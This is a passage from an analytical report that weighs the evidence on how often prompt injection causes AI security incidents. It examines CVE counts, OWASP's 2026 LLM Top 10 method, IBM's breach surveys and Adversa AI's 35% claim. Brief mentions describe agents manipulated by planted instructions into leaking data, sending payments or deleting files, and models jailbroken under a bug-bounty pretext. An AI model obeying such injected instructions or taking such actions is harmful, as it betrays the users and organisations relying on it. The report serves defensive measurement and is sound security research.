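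Both studies also cover only open-source software, so neither would include a flaw in a company's own chatbot or a jailbreak of a hosted model. In the supply chain study, 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities (66%) came from huntr, so the results partly reflect which bugs its hunters looked for and could get paid for. If bounty programs reject prompt injection reports as duplicates, as Thacker complains some do, hunters have less reason to submit them.

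### Trend Micro's count of AI vulnerabilities

In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro report a much larger figure, 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025. The 2,130 from 2025 make up 4.42% of all CVEs that year and are a 34.6% increase over 2024.

The count depends on a broad inclusion rule. The researchers searched 330,239 CVEs for keywords and had a language model check the matches. Of the resulting CVEs, 3,127 (51.4%) concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. A driver flaw can affect a company that runs its own models, but it may affect a gaming computer just as much. The category for LLM tools and applications contains 756 CVEs from 2025, about 1.6% of all CVEs that year.

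Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) uses a narrow rule for what counts as an AI-related CVE. It counts 13 confirmed cases in the part of 2025 it covers, three of them involving prompt injection, and four in 2024, all prompt injections. Girnus and colleagues count 1,583 AI-related CVEs for 2024. Prompt injection therefore accounts for all the 2024 vulnerabilities in Fluency's count, but almost certainly only a small fraction of those in the larger count, which includes driver bugs.

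Trend Micro's count gives no share for prompt injection. Its data lists a CWE type for only 664 of the 6,086 CVEs (11%). The ten most common types are all familiar, led by cross-site scripting with 62 and code injection with 45. Some of those code injections may have started with a prompt, but the published figures don't show how many.

Trend Micro sells security products and benefits if customers believe that AI risks are growing fast. The company publishes its method in the report and acknowledges that an audit of Google's TensorFlow software artificially raised the 2021 figure. But it interprets the growth in LLM vulnerabilities as a sign that attackers are targeting AI systems as they go into production. The data do not support that interpretation, because a CVE can come from an audit or a bug bounty with no attacker involved.

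### Flaws found and harm done

These databases count the flaws that people find and report, so the numbers rise when more people look, even if the software has not become less safe. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* anticipates that AI companies may soon find more vulnerabilities than the existing process was designed to handle. If these companies' tools are better at finding faulty code than at finding ways to manipulate a model, prompt injection's share of recorded vulnerabilities could fall even as attackers use it more.

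In some records, CISA notes whether a flaw has a public proof of concept or attackers are actively using it. The two newest prompt injection entries in CIRCL's list, for OpsTree REMS and the coding assistant DeepSeek-Reasonix, have only a proof of concept. None of the 17 vulnerabilities that vuln.today lists under CWE-1427 is in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. These entries therefore cannot be counted as incidents. They are only weak evidence that prompt injection does little damage, since few vulnerabilities carry the label and attacks on hosted products may not be recorded in CVE.

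Wang and colleagues got closer to real-world risk by examining 63,243 LLM services that anyone could reach over the internet. They found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely, but they did not measure how many attackers had done so.

The gaps also affect people who use CVE data for other purposes. Nagaraja and Bahsi estimated how easily attackers could exploit their model hospital assistant from the scores of representative CVEs. For LLM-specific attacks with no matching CVE, they had to make their own assumptions. OWASP's incident corpus also draws on vulnerability databases, so it can have the same gaps.

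Many incidents never produce a CVE. Only one of the eight incidents in an OWASP quarterly review has a CVE number. The Drift thefts don't obviously belong in the CVE database, but the REMS flaw has an entry even though its known effect is to let a user read the assistant's instructions.

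## The OWASP corpus of 7,714 incidents

OWASP is a nonprofit foundation best known for its Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project publishes a similar list for products built on language models. For the 2026 edition, which came out in early August, the project collected thousands of incident records and sorted them by type. Unlike the studies of open-source flaws, the collection also covers harm that AI systems caused.

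### How OWASP made the list

Earlier editions relied on a vote among hundreds of security practitioners. For 2026, OWASP added data in these steps, according to ReversingLabs, which quotes the project's co-chair Steve Wilson:

1. Practitioners voted on which risks matter most, as before.
2. The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI.
3. It built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a type of risk. They found enough detail to sort 6,639 records (86%).
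4. It combined the two results, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter.

Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking. The project leads still trusted the vote more, writing that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgment (quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*). They expected the data's quarter of the weight to move an entry by about a tier when the data and the vote were far apart.

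It is unclear exactly how OWASP combined the vote and the incident data, but it probably didn't average the ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh on incidents, so its weighted average would be at least (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 11) = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure seems to have come second on both, because it is second on the final list and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes its vote and data as fully agreeing. Its average would then be 2, which would have put it ahead of prompt injection, but prompt injection is first on the final list.

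OWASP may have combined scores instead. If prompt injection scored 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents, its overall score would be 76.25, just ahead of the 73.75 for an entry that scored 70 in the vote and 85 on incidents. Prompt injection would need a wide lead in the vote to stay ahead this way. The project leads may also have used their own judgment, since Invicti, a security vendor, says prompt injection kept its place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count.

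In either case, first place on this list mostly measures what practitioners worry about, so it doesn't show that prompt injection causes the most incidents.

### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

The table lists the ten entries. The last column is an interpretation of what each name refers to, and it matters for the counts.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
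| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A way to attack the model |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A result |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | A weakness around the model |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The place where a fault came in, such as another company's code |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | A way to attack the model through its data or training |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A result (high costs or an outage) and the missing limits that allow it |
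| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A result, often with no attacker |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | A result |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A component, the index that a RAG system searches |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A weakness around the model |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had used raw incidents alone. Misinformation moved up two places because it ranked near the top in the incident record, although voters had ranked it near the bottom.

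The vote and the data nearly agreed on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Invicti calls disclosure the only entry on which they fully agree, but says in the same article that they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, also picks excessive agency as the closer match in the announcement by OWASP (2026). His company sells protection against that risk, although its climb from sixth to third suggests that many voters agreed with him.

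Some changes in rank did not come from the incident data. Unbounded consumption rose four places because practitioners had become more worried about the cost of attacks, according to Help Net Security. Improper output handling fell to last even though OWASP widened its scope. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the other risks had become more urgent, not because the risk itself had shrunk. A lower rank is therefore poor evidence that incidents became less common.

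### How large prompt injection's share could be

OWASP's announcement and the press and vendor accounts of the list don't give incident counts for any category. But if prompt injection was outside the top ten, at least ten other categories had at least as many records. With one label per record, prompt injection could have had at most one-eleventh of the 6,639 sorted records, or 603 records (9%).

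The true figure would be lower if a few categories were much larger than the rest. For example, if the two largest categories held half of the records, at least nine others would share the remaining half, and prompt injection could account for at most 368 records (5.5%).

The limit is weaker if classifiers could assign several labels to a record. With an average of two labels per record, there would be 13,278 labels. Up to 1,207 of them could be for prompt injection, which would then appear in as many as 18% of the records. None of the accounts makes clear whether OWASP allowed more than one label per record. In its earlier quarterly round-ups, OWASP (2025) listed "relevant vulnerabilities", in the plural, for each incident, but the classifiers may have worked differently.

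The classifiers could not sort another 1,075 records, more than the 603 that prompt injection could have had under the one-label rule. If every unsorted record involved prompt injection, which is very unlikely, its share of the full corpus could reach 22%. But records with little detail may well differ from the others, because a company that doesn't know how an intruder steered its assistant will probably publish a short notice, while a researcher who reports a faulty library usually explains the fault.

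The ranking is compatible with Wang and colleagues' 4.5% whether each record could have only one label or several. It is compatible with Shifat and colleagues' 18% only if records could have several. The comparison is loose because both studies covered only open-source software.

### Causes and results in one list

The list mixes causes with results, so a single incident can fit several entries. This matters most if each record got only one label, because the classifier then had to choose one of them.

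Some of the cases discussed earlier show how much difference the choice could make. The labels below are plausible, but they do not come from OWASP.

| Case | Label based on how it started | Label based on the damage or the missing control |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure or improper output handling |
| Cline | Prompt injection | Supply chain |
| Grok's wallet | Prompt injection | Excessive agency |
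| ChatGPT cache bug | Supply chain | Sensitive information disclosure |

Prompt injection accounts for three of the four cases under the labels in the middle column and none under those in the right column. The new edition makes the EchoLeak example more ambiguous. Invicti notes that improper output handling now explicitly covers programs that automatically load outside resources mentioned in a model's answer, which is how data could leave Copilot.

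Incidents labeled excessive agency probably include more uncounted prompt injections than those under any other label. Infosecurity Magazine describes excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. The label therefore fits both a coding agent that deletes a database by mistake and one that deletes it by following instructions on a web page. Bargury advises containing what a "fooled agent" can reach, so he evidently has manipulated agents in mind as well as ones that make mistakes.

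Sensitive information disclosure has the same problem to a lesser degree. In the typical case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, users accidentally enter confidential data into a model and it later appears in someone else's session. That involves no manipulation. But when a planted instruction causes the leak, a news report may still be mostly about the leaked data.

Automated classifiers may make this worse, because they can use only the text of the record. Even human readers disagree about such labels, as the two researchers in the GitHub advisory study did at first. The accounts of OWASP's method don't report how often the classifiers agreed with human experts.

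A separate MIT project, which uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, has published a check of its classifications. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents under five schemes, and the project compared their answers with those of eight models. Ten incidents are too few to estimate the error rate for an uncommon category. MIT's *Incident overview* claims that the project's tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but says that some misclassifications probably remain.

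Small error rates matter a lot for a category with few records. Suppose the corpus contained 400 prompt injections and the classifiers found 280 of them. If they also gave that label to 2% of the other 6,239 records, they would add 125 false cases. The total of 405 would be close to the true count, but nearly a third of the records in it would be mislabeled. If reports systematically emphasized the damage over the method, the missed cases would outnumber the false ones and the total would be too low.

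### What counts as an incident in the corpus

OWASP's announcement refers to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", and Help Net Security refers to 6,639 "real incidents". But at least part of the corpus comes from vulnerability databases, which mostly record flaws with no known victim, so not all 7,714 records are breaches. The corpus also includes general AI harms, which readers of Invicti's article might miss because it mentions only the vulnerability databases as a source.

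The corpus is also so large that it probably covers several years, or includes many records that are not about LLM products, or both. Trend Micro's researchers used a broad definition of AI-related software and still found only 756 CVEs for LLM tools and applications in 2025, about a tenth of the number of records in the corpus. The project leads' phrase "one noisy year" could mean either that all the records date from a single year or that this was the first year in which they used such data.

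Some public datasets of this kind openly use a broad definition of "incident". One is *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which includes any real-world exploitation, disclosed vulnerability, credible research demonstration or sufficiently detailed red-team finding. It also has an entry for each test in garak, a tool that checks models for known weaknesses. Each test is a type of attack that somebody could try, with no date or victim. The dataset's June 2026 release had 7,725 entries, almost as many as OWASP's corpus, but no evidence shows that the two are the same.

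That dataset also allows several OWASP labels per entry. When its software finds two entries about the same event, it merges them and keeps all their labels, so a widely reported event can collect more labels than an obscure one. Users can filter the data because each entry has a category, such as "real-world" or "research", and a mark showing how carefully someone vetted it. A similar breakdown of OWASP's 6,639 records would show how many prompt injections had a victim.

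The mix of sources may also explain why misinformation ranked high. A database of AI harms includes false answers that a model gave without being attacked. CVE contains few such cases, because a wrong answer usually isn't a flaw in a particular version of a product. If most of the misinformation records came from the harm database, the high rank would partly reflect OWASP's decision to include that database. A corpus drawn only from vulnerability databases would probably have ranked misinformation much lower.

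Most of the misinformation records would also fall outside this report's definition of an incident, which requires a breach or a security failure. Removing them would raise prompt injection's share. For example, if the corpus had 300 prompt injections and 2,000 cases of misinformation, removing the misinformation cases would raise prompt injection from 4.5% of all sorted records to 6.5% of the rest.

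Help Net Security quotes the project leads as limiting this list to models that are components of an application. Once a model can call tools and carry memory between sessions, its risks belong on OWASP's separate list for agents. If the classifiers applied that limit strictly, they would have left out many of the most damaging injections. But excessive agency ranks high in the incident data, which suggests that they did not apply it strictly, since an incident in that category usually requires a model that can act.

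### Testing the defense effect

OWASP argues that prompt injection deserves first place despite its low count, which it attributes to a defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the public count understates the risk.

This is plausible, but a low count has several possible explanations. In the invented figures below, the public record contains the same eight prompt injections every time.

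| Explanation | Attempts | Actual incidents | Incidents on record | Recorded as prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses stop nearly all attacks | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Few attackers try | 50 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Victims don't notice or don't report | 10,000 | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| Analysts use other labels | 10,000 | 400 | 300 | 8 |

If defenses stop the attacks, the low incident count is roughly right, but attackers are trying more often than it would appear. The count is also right if few attackers try. If victims miss the attacks or analysts label them as something else, the count is too low, and prompt injection has caused far more harm than the record shows. OWASP's sentence leaves unclear which explanation applies. A "clean" exploit that never reaches a database could have failed, the victim could have kept it quiet, or analysts could have given it another label because it was mixed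 up with other faults.

Invicti says without qualification that low counts mean the defenses are working. But the same article describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended way to attack, so defenses cannot explain a low count for those attacks.

The interpretation of the defense effect also depends on which defenses produce it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The software executive Pete Pickerill added that every mitigation on the list limits damage after an injection has succeeded. If they are right, many injections fool the model, but the code and permissions around it keep them from doing harm. The defense effect would then support the view that whether manipulating a model leads to an incident depends largely on weaknesses in the system around it.

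Another objection is that companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incident record. Effort alone doesn't keep a risk out of the databases. OWASP could fairly reply that leaks have many causes, so they continue even if companies block most of them. But leaks are also easier to count. Meta had to report its hijacked Instagram accounts to the state of Maine whatever the cause, while no similar report follows when an assistant obeys a hidden instruction and nobody notices.

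Better evidence could separate the explanations:

- **Company logs.** A company could publish how many injected prompts reached its products, how many changed the model's behavior, and how many caused harm. Many attempts with few harmful results would support the defense effect, provided that the monitoring could detect successes.
- **Planted tests.** A company could place 100 harmless injections in its own documents, each telling the assistant to send dummy data outside. If 40 worked and its monitoring noticed four, about nine in ten successes would be going unrecorded at that company.
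- **Changes in monitoring.** If successful attacks go unnoticed, companies that install better logging should suddenly find more of them. If defenses are stopping the attacks, better logging should mostly reveal blocked attempts.
- **Comparisons between products.** Under the defense effect, products with weak protection should have more prompt injection incidents than similar products with strong protection and about as many attempts.

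The evidence so far falls far short of this. Google and Unit 42 found injected prompts on public web pages, so some attackers probably do try prompt injection, but these findings don't show how often it works. The experiment by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues suggests that models alone provide little defense. Attackers may also have little reason to craft a clever prompt when a weak password like McHire's would let them in.

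All four explanations are probably true to some extent. The labeling problem is worth checking first because that would take the least work. OWASP already has the records, so two people could read a random sample of 200 labeled excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure and look for text that misled a model. If they found it in 40, about one in five records in those categories would involve prompt manipulation that the count missed because each record has only one label.

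## What surveys of breached organizations report

Vulnerability databases and OWASP's corpus contain only what somebody chose to publish. Surveys can also cover breaches that companies kept quiet, because employees can answer in confidence. The best-known survey is the annual Cost of a Data Breach study. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts it, and IBM sponsors, analyzes and publishes it.

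The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Ponemon interviewed more than 3,500 security and business leaders, or about six per organization (FM magazine, *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge*, 2026).

### Which breaches the study can include

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines a breach as an event that potentially puts personal, financial or other confidential records at risk. Nobody has to steal the records, so DeepSeek's open database would qualify, although it is only an exposure under the stricter definition used here.

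The study also leaves out very small and very large breaches. Those included in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). McHire, where 64 million records were accessible, would be too big. The theft from Grok's wallet would not qualify because the attacker took money, not records. Any company that lost a few thousand customer records through Drift could be in the sample. The study is therefore poorly suited to finding manipulated agents that send payments or delete files.

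IBM's survey also covers more than language models. IBM asks about "AI models or applications", and its 2025 report mentions autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis when explaining one type of attack.

The share of organizations reporting a breach of an AI model or application rose from 13% (about 78 organizations) in the 2025 edition of IBM's report to 21% (about 126) in the 2026 edition, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Baker Donelson. Every organization in the study had suffered some breach, so these percentages don't apply to companies in general.

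Another 8% of organizations in the 2025 edition did not know whether their breach had involved an AI incident. If all of them had had one, the 2025 figure would already have been 21%, so the increase could come partly from companies getting better at recognizing such incidents. Ponemon also recruits different organizations each year and does not sample them at random. Chance would rarely produce an eight-point gap between two random samples of this size, but IBM warns readers not to apply margins of error to these results.

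### Causes in the 2025 edition

The 2025 report has a full table of causes for organizations that had an AI incident. Each organization could give more than one answer. The third column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Type of AI incident | Share of affected organizations | Approximate number, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, including compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins | 30% | 23 |
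| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

(An API is an interface through which one program uses another.)

So the 17% figure for prompt injection comes from about 13 organizations, or 2% of the 600 in the study. Even if the 78 organizations were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 26%.

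The percentages add up to 107%, so if every affected organization gave at least one of these answers, no more than about 7% can have given two or more. That is surprisingly few, because most prompt injections in the sample of GitHub advisories also involved a fault in the surrounding software, as did the incidents involving Cline and Grok's wallet. A likely explanation is that most interviewees named only what they saw as the main cause. The 17% would then leave out incidents in which an injected prompt was necessary but the company blamed a plug-in. It is also possible, but less likely, that real breaches are simpler than published flaws.

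The list of answers made this worse, because four of the five are attacks on a model or its data, and none is an open database, a stolen password or an account with too much access. A company whose assistant followed a planted instruction and then used excessive permissions could report the planted instruction but not the permissions. A company whose chat logs were stored on an unprotected server would have had to choose an answer that fit poorly or none at all.

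Some incidents in the other categories may also have involved manipulation. Model evasion, as the report describes it, means making a model misbehave by manipulating its inputs, which includes prompt injection. If every evasion case was a manipulated prompt, the share would be as high as 38%. But some of these cases were probably older kinds of attack, such as slightly altering an image so that a recognition system misreads it.

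The reported frequency of model inversion is harder to believe. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines it as inferring or reconstructing sensitive training data by analyzing a model's outputs. None of the public cases described earlier involved it, yet about 19 organizations reported it in one year. Some interviewees may have used the term whenever a chatbot revealed customer data, including data it had just looked up in a database. Such a leak could come from a manipulated prompt, a permission failure or both. Ponemon interviewed chief executives and heads of finance as well as security staff. It doesn't record which organization had which breach, so nobody outside the study can check whether the breaches were classified correctly.

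### Causes in the 2026 edition

The two most common causes of breaches involving AI models or applications in 2026, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads and compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins. IBM's announcement calls both "weaknesses in surrounding systems".

The first of these is nearly the same category as supply chain compromise in 2025, which was at 30%. Its share fell slightly, although the number of organizations reporting it rose from about 23 to about 34. Cloud misconfiguration is not in the 2025 table. The surrounding system therefore looks more prominent in 2026 at least partly because the published results now have two categories for it.

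Neither IBM's announcement nor the press reports on the study give a share for prompt injection. But if the two leading causes accounted for 27% each, prompt injection was a factor in at most about 34 of the 126 organizations that had an AI incident, or 6% of all 602 in the study.

The announcement also doesn't mention whether organizations could name several causes this time. If each could name only one, 54% of the affected organizations named one of the two leading causes. If they could name several, some may have named both, and the share that named at least one is between 27% and 54%. Either way, at least 46% named neither.

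Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the figures allow. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) contrasts "mundane infrastructure gaps" with exotic attacks on models. That fairly describes the two leading causes, but barely addresses all the others together. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, writes that the problem rarely starts with the model. His evidence is that in about one in five affected companies, the attacker came in through an API, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. That figure conflicts with IBM's 27%, and if it were right, it would leave four in five companies unexplained.

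The study doesn't show that attacks on models were in the majority either, because the remaining 46% or more may include stolen passwords and other faults outside the model.

IBM found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors, and concludes that how companies manage and secure AI matters more than whether they build or buy it. That may well be true, but the similar rates are not evidence that weaknesses in the surrounding system cause more incidents than prompt injection does. All current language models mix instructions with data, so the rates would also be similar if prompt injection caused most incidents.

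### What the incidents cost

In IBM's 2026 study, the two most expensive types of AI incident were those involving model inversion, with an average loss of $6.07 million, and those involving prompt injection, with an average of $5.89 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. These figures measure severity rather than frequency, so prompt injection can rank near the top on cost and still be a rare cause of incidents.

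IBM's researchers, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive (2026), explain that attacks of this kind "undermine how AI models reason and respond", so a company has to restore trust in the model as well as repair its systems. This explanation is plausible, since it is hard to prove that a model will not be manipulated again.

The group of organizations that reported prompt injection is small, so its makeup could explain the $0.9 million gap. Breaches in the United States cost $11.5 million on average. If 20 organizations reported prompt injection, replacing three at the global average with three at the American average would raise the group's mean by nearly $1 million, more than the whole gap. The figures also cover the entire cost of each breach, so if a company suffered a prompt injection and had a misconfigured cloud account, the same cost could count towards both.

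The extra cost is also new. In the 2025 edition, incidents involving AI models cost an average of $4.46 million, almost the same as the overall average of $4.44 million.

Joos reports that breaches involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million in 2026, compared with $4.70 million for other breaches. The overall average of $4.99 million implies that about 46% of the breaches involved AI, so this group is probably much wider than the 21% of organizations whose models or applications were the target. It may include companies where employees used unapproved AI tools.

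IBM's headline finding is that AI enabled one in four malicious breaches, at an average cost of $6 million. This is easy to confuse with the previous two figures, but it covers attacks that used AI, mostly deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware, rather than attacks on AI systems. Security Management mistakenly gives $6 million as the average cost of all breaches.

### Missing access controls

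The most widely reported finding is that 92% of the organizations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls for their AI systems, compared with 97% in the 2025 edition. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) gives two examples of missing controls: role-based access, which ties a person's permissions to their job, and multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password.

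A missing control is a cause of an incident only if the control would have prevented it, so this finding doesn't show that permission failures caused 92% of incidents. Multifactor authentication, for example, would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee who asked Copilot the question was properly logged in. A company without multifactor authentication could lose data the same way and would truthfully tell Ponemon that it lacked the control.

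IBM reports that only 40% of organizations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If these controls made no difference, about 60% of the affected organizations would still have lacked them.

The real figure is 92%, though, which needs explaining. The published percentages allow a rough comparison, assuming both questions covered the same controls and all 602 organizations answered the second one.

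| | Had an AI incident | Had another kind of breach, or unsure | Total | Share with an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 | 4% |
| Did not use them | 116 | 245 | 361 | 32% |

On these figures, organizations without the controls were about eight times as likely to have had an AI incident as those with them. If that ratio proved correct, it would be good evidence that permissions matter.

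The difference may not hold up, because the two findings are worded differently. The 92% lacked "proper" controls, while the 40% used controls. A security chief is unlikely to describe a chatbot's controls as proper just after it has leaked customer records. If about 40 of the 116 organizations did have some access controls but no longer considered them adequate, they would belong in the top row. The difference would then disappear, with 50 AI incidents among 241 organizations (21%) in the top row and 76 among 361 (21%) in the bottom row.

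Another problem is that the sample contains only organizations that had a breach, so it leaves out any company whose access controls prevented every breach. The table can show which kind of breach an organization had, but not how likely it was to have one. Companies that use access controls for AI probably also do other things well, such as keeping software up to date.

A better study would compare companies that use similar AI products on a similar scale, recording which have the controls before any incidents occur and counting incidents in both groups over the following year. A large company could learn more by introducing the controls to its departments in random order and comparing the departments that have them with those still waiting.

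Ponemon could also run a simpler check on its existing interviews by calculating the share without access controls, 92% overall, separately for each cause. Access controls should matter much more when a stranger opens a database than when an authorized user's assistant reads a malicious email. If the share were equally high in both groups, the missing controls would look more like a general sign of weak security than the reason for the incidents.

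### Employees who use unapproved AI tools

IBM separately counts incidents involving "shadow AI", which is AI that employees use without their employer's approval or oversight. Baker Donelson reports that such incidents rose from 20% in the 2025 edition to 43% in the 2026 edition, making them about twice as common as attacks on AI models or applications.

Whether an incident counts as shadow AI depends on company policy as much as on what happened. The Samsung employees who gave ChatGPT source code were allowed to use it, so their leak would not have counted, but the same leak after Samsung's ban would have. IBM also worded its 2025 question broadly, asking whether an organization had experienced a security incident "involving" shadow AI, so the tool may have played only a small part.

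Including shadow AI incidents in the total would reduce prompt injection's share. In the 2025 edition, about 78 organizations had an incident involving an AI model or application, and about 120 had one involving shadow AI. Some organizations may have had both, so the combined total is between 120 and 198. If none of the shadow AI incidents involved an injected prompt, the 13 organizations that reported prompt injection would make up 7% to 11% of the total instead of 17%. However, most leaks through unapproved tools probably resemble Samsung's, so they don't belong in a count of failed AI products.

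### Why the surveys cannot be combined

The 250 respondents to a 2026 survey by the security company HiddenLayer most often cited malware in the public repositories where developers download models and code as the source of AI breaches (35%). Check Point, another security company, surveyed 1,042 people and reported 41% for unauthorized AI use, 37% for AI-generated attack content, and 32% for data leaked to or through AI services.

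The leading results from the IBM, HiddenLayer and Check Point surveys measure different things, so their similar percentages don't show that the surveys agree. IBM's 30% in 2025 refers to a way into an AI product, HiddenLayer's 35% to a source of harmful files, and Check Point's 41% to something employees do.

The percentages also have different bases. IBM's 30% is a share of the 78 organizations that had an AI incident, and equals about 4% of all the breached organizations in that study. It cannot be averaged with a percentage of everyone who answered a questionnaire. IBM counts organizations, while in a survey of individuals the same breach may be counted twice if two people from the same company describe it.

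Weighting the results by sample size would only hide these problems. Check Point would count for more than four times as much as HiddenLayer, although none of its three figures isolates prompt injection. One of them covers attack content generated by AI, which is not a failure of an AI product. A leak "through" an AI service could come from a planted instruction, a software bug or an employee's mistake. The three figures add up to 110%, so if they are percentages of the same group, some respondents must have chosen more than one.

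Verizon's 2026 breach report, which also covers unapproved AI use, relies on incident records from its own investigators and outside contributors. These records can contain forensic detail that an interviewee wouldn't know. But they are hard to combine with survey answers, because an employee who pastes a file into an unapproved chatbot creates a risk that may never lead to a breach an investigator sees.

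All the sponsors sell something related to their findings:

| Sponsor | Finding it emphasizes | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Weak access controls and faults in surrounding systems | Data security software, access management and consulting |
| HiddenLayer | Malware in public repositories | Protection for AI models, including scans of model files |
| Check Point | Unauthorized AI use and leaks through AI services | Firewalls and tools that control how employees use AI |
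| Verizon | Unapproved AI use | Network and security services for businesses |

IBM's article on the 2026 study ends with advertisements for its data security products. The figures may still be accurate, and a company may well sell a product because it has seen the problem. The sponsor is more likely to influence the choice of questions and answer options, for example when a list has four kinds of attack on models but no entry for a stolen password.

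Surveys could produce comparable figures if they asked every affected organization whether its incident required manipulating the model, exploiting a weakness in the system around it, or both. Many interviewees would have to answer "don't know", and it would be useful to report how many did, because the current tables count guesses the same as findings from forensic investigations.

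## Published lists of AI incidents

Survey respondents are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what caused their breaches. Hand-assembled lists name their cases, which makes their percentages easier to check. The share of cases that involved prompt manipulation ranges from none to all across these lists, mostly because compilers choose different cases and partly because the cases can be counted in different ways.

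Compilers usually search news stories, researchers' articles and company notices, pick the cases that seem most important, and categorize each one. OWASP (2025) uses online sources and direct reports for its regular round-ups, and readers can submit cases through a form or a Slack channel. The round-ups include both documented exploits and research that uncovers vulnerabilities. The round-up for the second quarter of 2025 opens with a jailbreak of GPT-4.1 and a scam in which criminals used a deepfake voice against banks. The scam used AI as a tool for the attack, so it doesn't show how AI products fail.

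Counting incidents from published lists favors the kinds people like to write about. A hidden instruction that fools a chatbot makes a better story than a stolen password, and a researcher who discovers such an instruction has good reason to publish it. Classifying one case differently also matters more in a short list. In a list of ten, it changes a category's share by ten percentage points.

### The claim that prompt injection causes 35% of incidents

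The often-repeated claim that prompt injection causes 35% of AI security incidents comes from *Top AI Security Incidents* (2025) by Adversa AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. According to the report's web page, prompt-based exploits caused 35.3% of "all documented AI incidents", and 70.6% involved generative AI.

These percentages match 6 and 12 cases out of 17. Adversa AI mentions 17 case studies in its launch announcement but 16 on the report's page. The base can't be 16, because 5 of 16 is 31.3% and 6 of 16 is 37.5%, and neither matches the lower percentage. "All documented AI incidents" therefore almost certainly means 17 cases from 2023 to 2025 that the company selected.

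Even if Adversa AI had drawn the 17 cases at random, the 95% interval for 6 of 17 would run from about 17% to 59% (using the Wilson method, which suits small samples). The interval accounts only for chance, and selection by a company that sells tests for this kind of attack could easily matter more.

The categories also overlap. Adversa AI ranks prompt injection ahead of "unsafe outputs" and "data leakage", but an injected prompt can cause both. Relabeling one case could change the headline figure. The report includes Amazon Q, for example, where the intruder got into the release process with a GitHub token, not by manipulating a model. If Adversa AI counted it among the six, reclassifying it would reduce the share to 5 of 17, or 29%.

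Adversa AI also claims that simple prompts caused losses of more than $100,000 across platforms such as ElizaOS, AiXBT and Chevrolet. There is no record of the Chevrolet dealership selling a car at the $1 price, so the losses must have come from elsewhere. Adversa AI further claims that incidents have more than doubled since 2024. With only 17 cases over three years, a rise from 5 to 11 would be enough to support that claim.

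The launch announcement also attributes most breaches to improper validation, gaps in infrastructure and missing human oversight, a finding that gets much less attention than the 35% figure. The two are compatible, because an incident that started with a prompt may also have depended on a missing check.

### Eight incidents from early 2026

OWASP (2026) also reviewed eight incidents from January 1 to April 11, 2026, in a report it describes as not exhaustive. Claw Times, an anonymous news site, lists all eight, and SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* covers three of them in more detail. Only one of the eight has a CVE number, for a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building applications on language models.

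In its review, OWASP matches each case to its Top 10 for LLM applications and its separate Top 10 for agents. According to Claw Times, it labels the theft of data from Mexican government agencies as excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure, and tool misuse and exploitation, but not as prompt injection. Yet the attackers got AI models to help by claiming to look for bug bounties, and OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Searching the review for the prompt injection label would therefore miss this case.

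The table uses the two causal tests to recode the eight cases by whether each incident required the manipulation and whether it required a weakness outside the model. The codes are judgments based on short public accounts.

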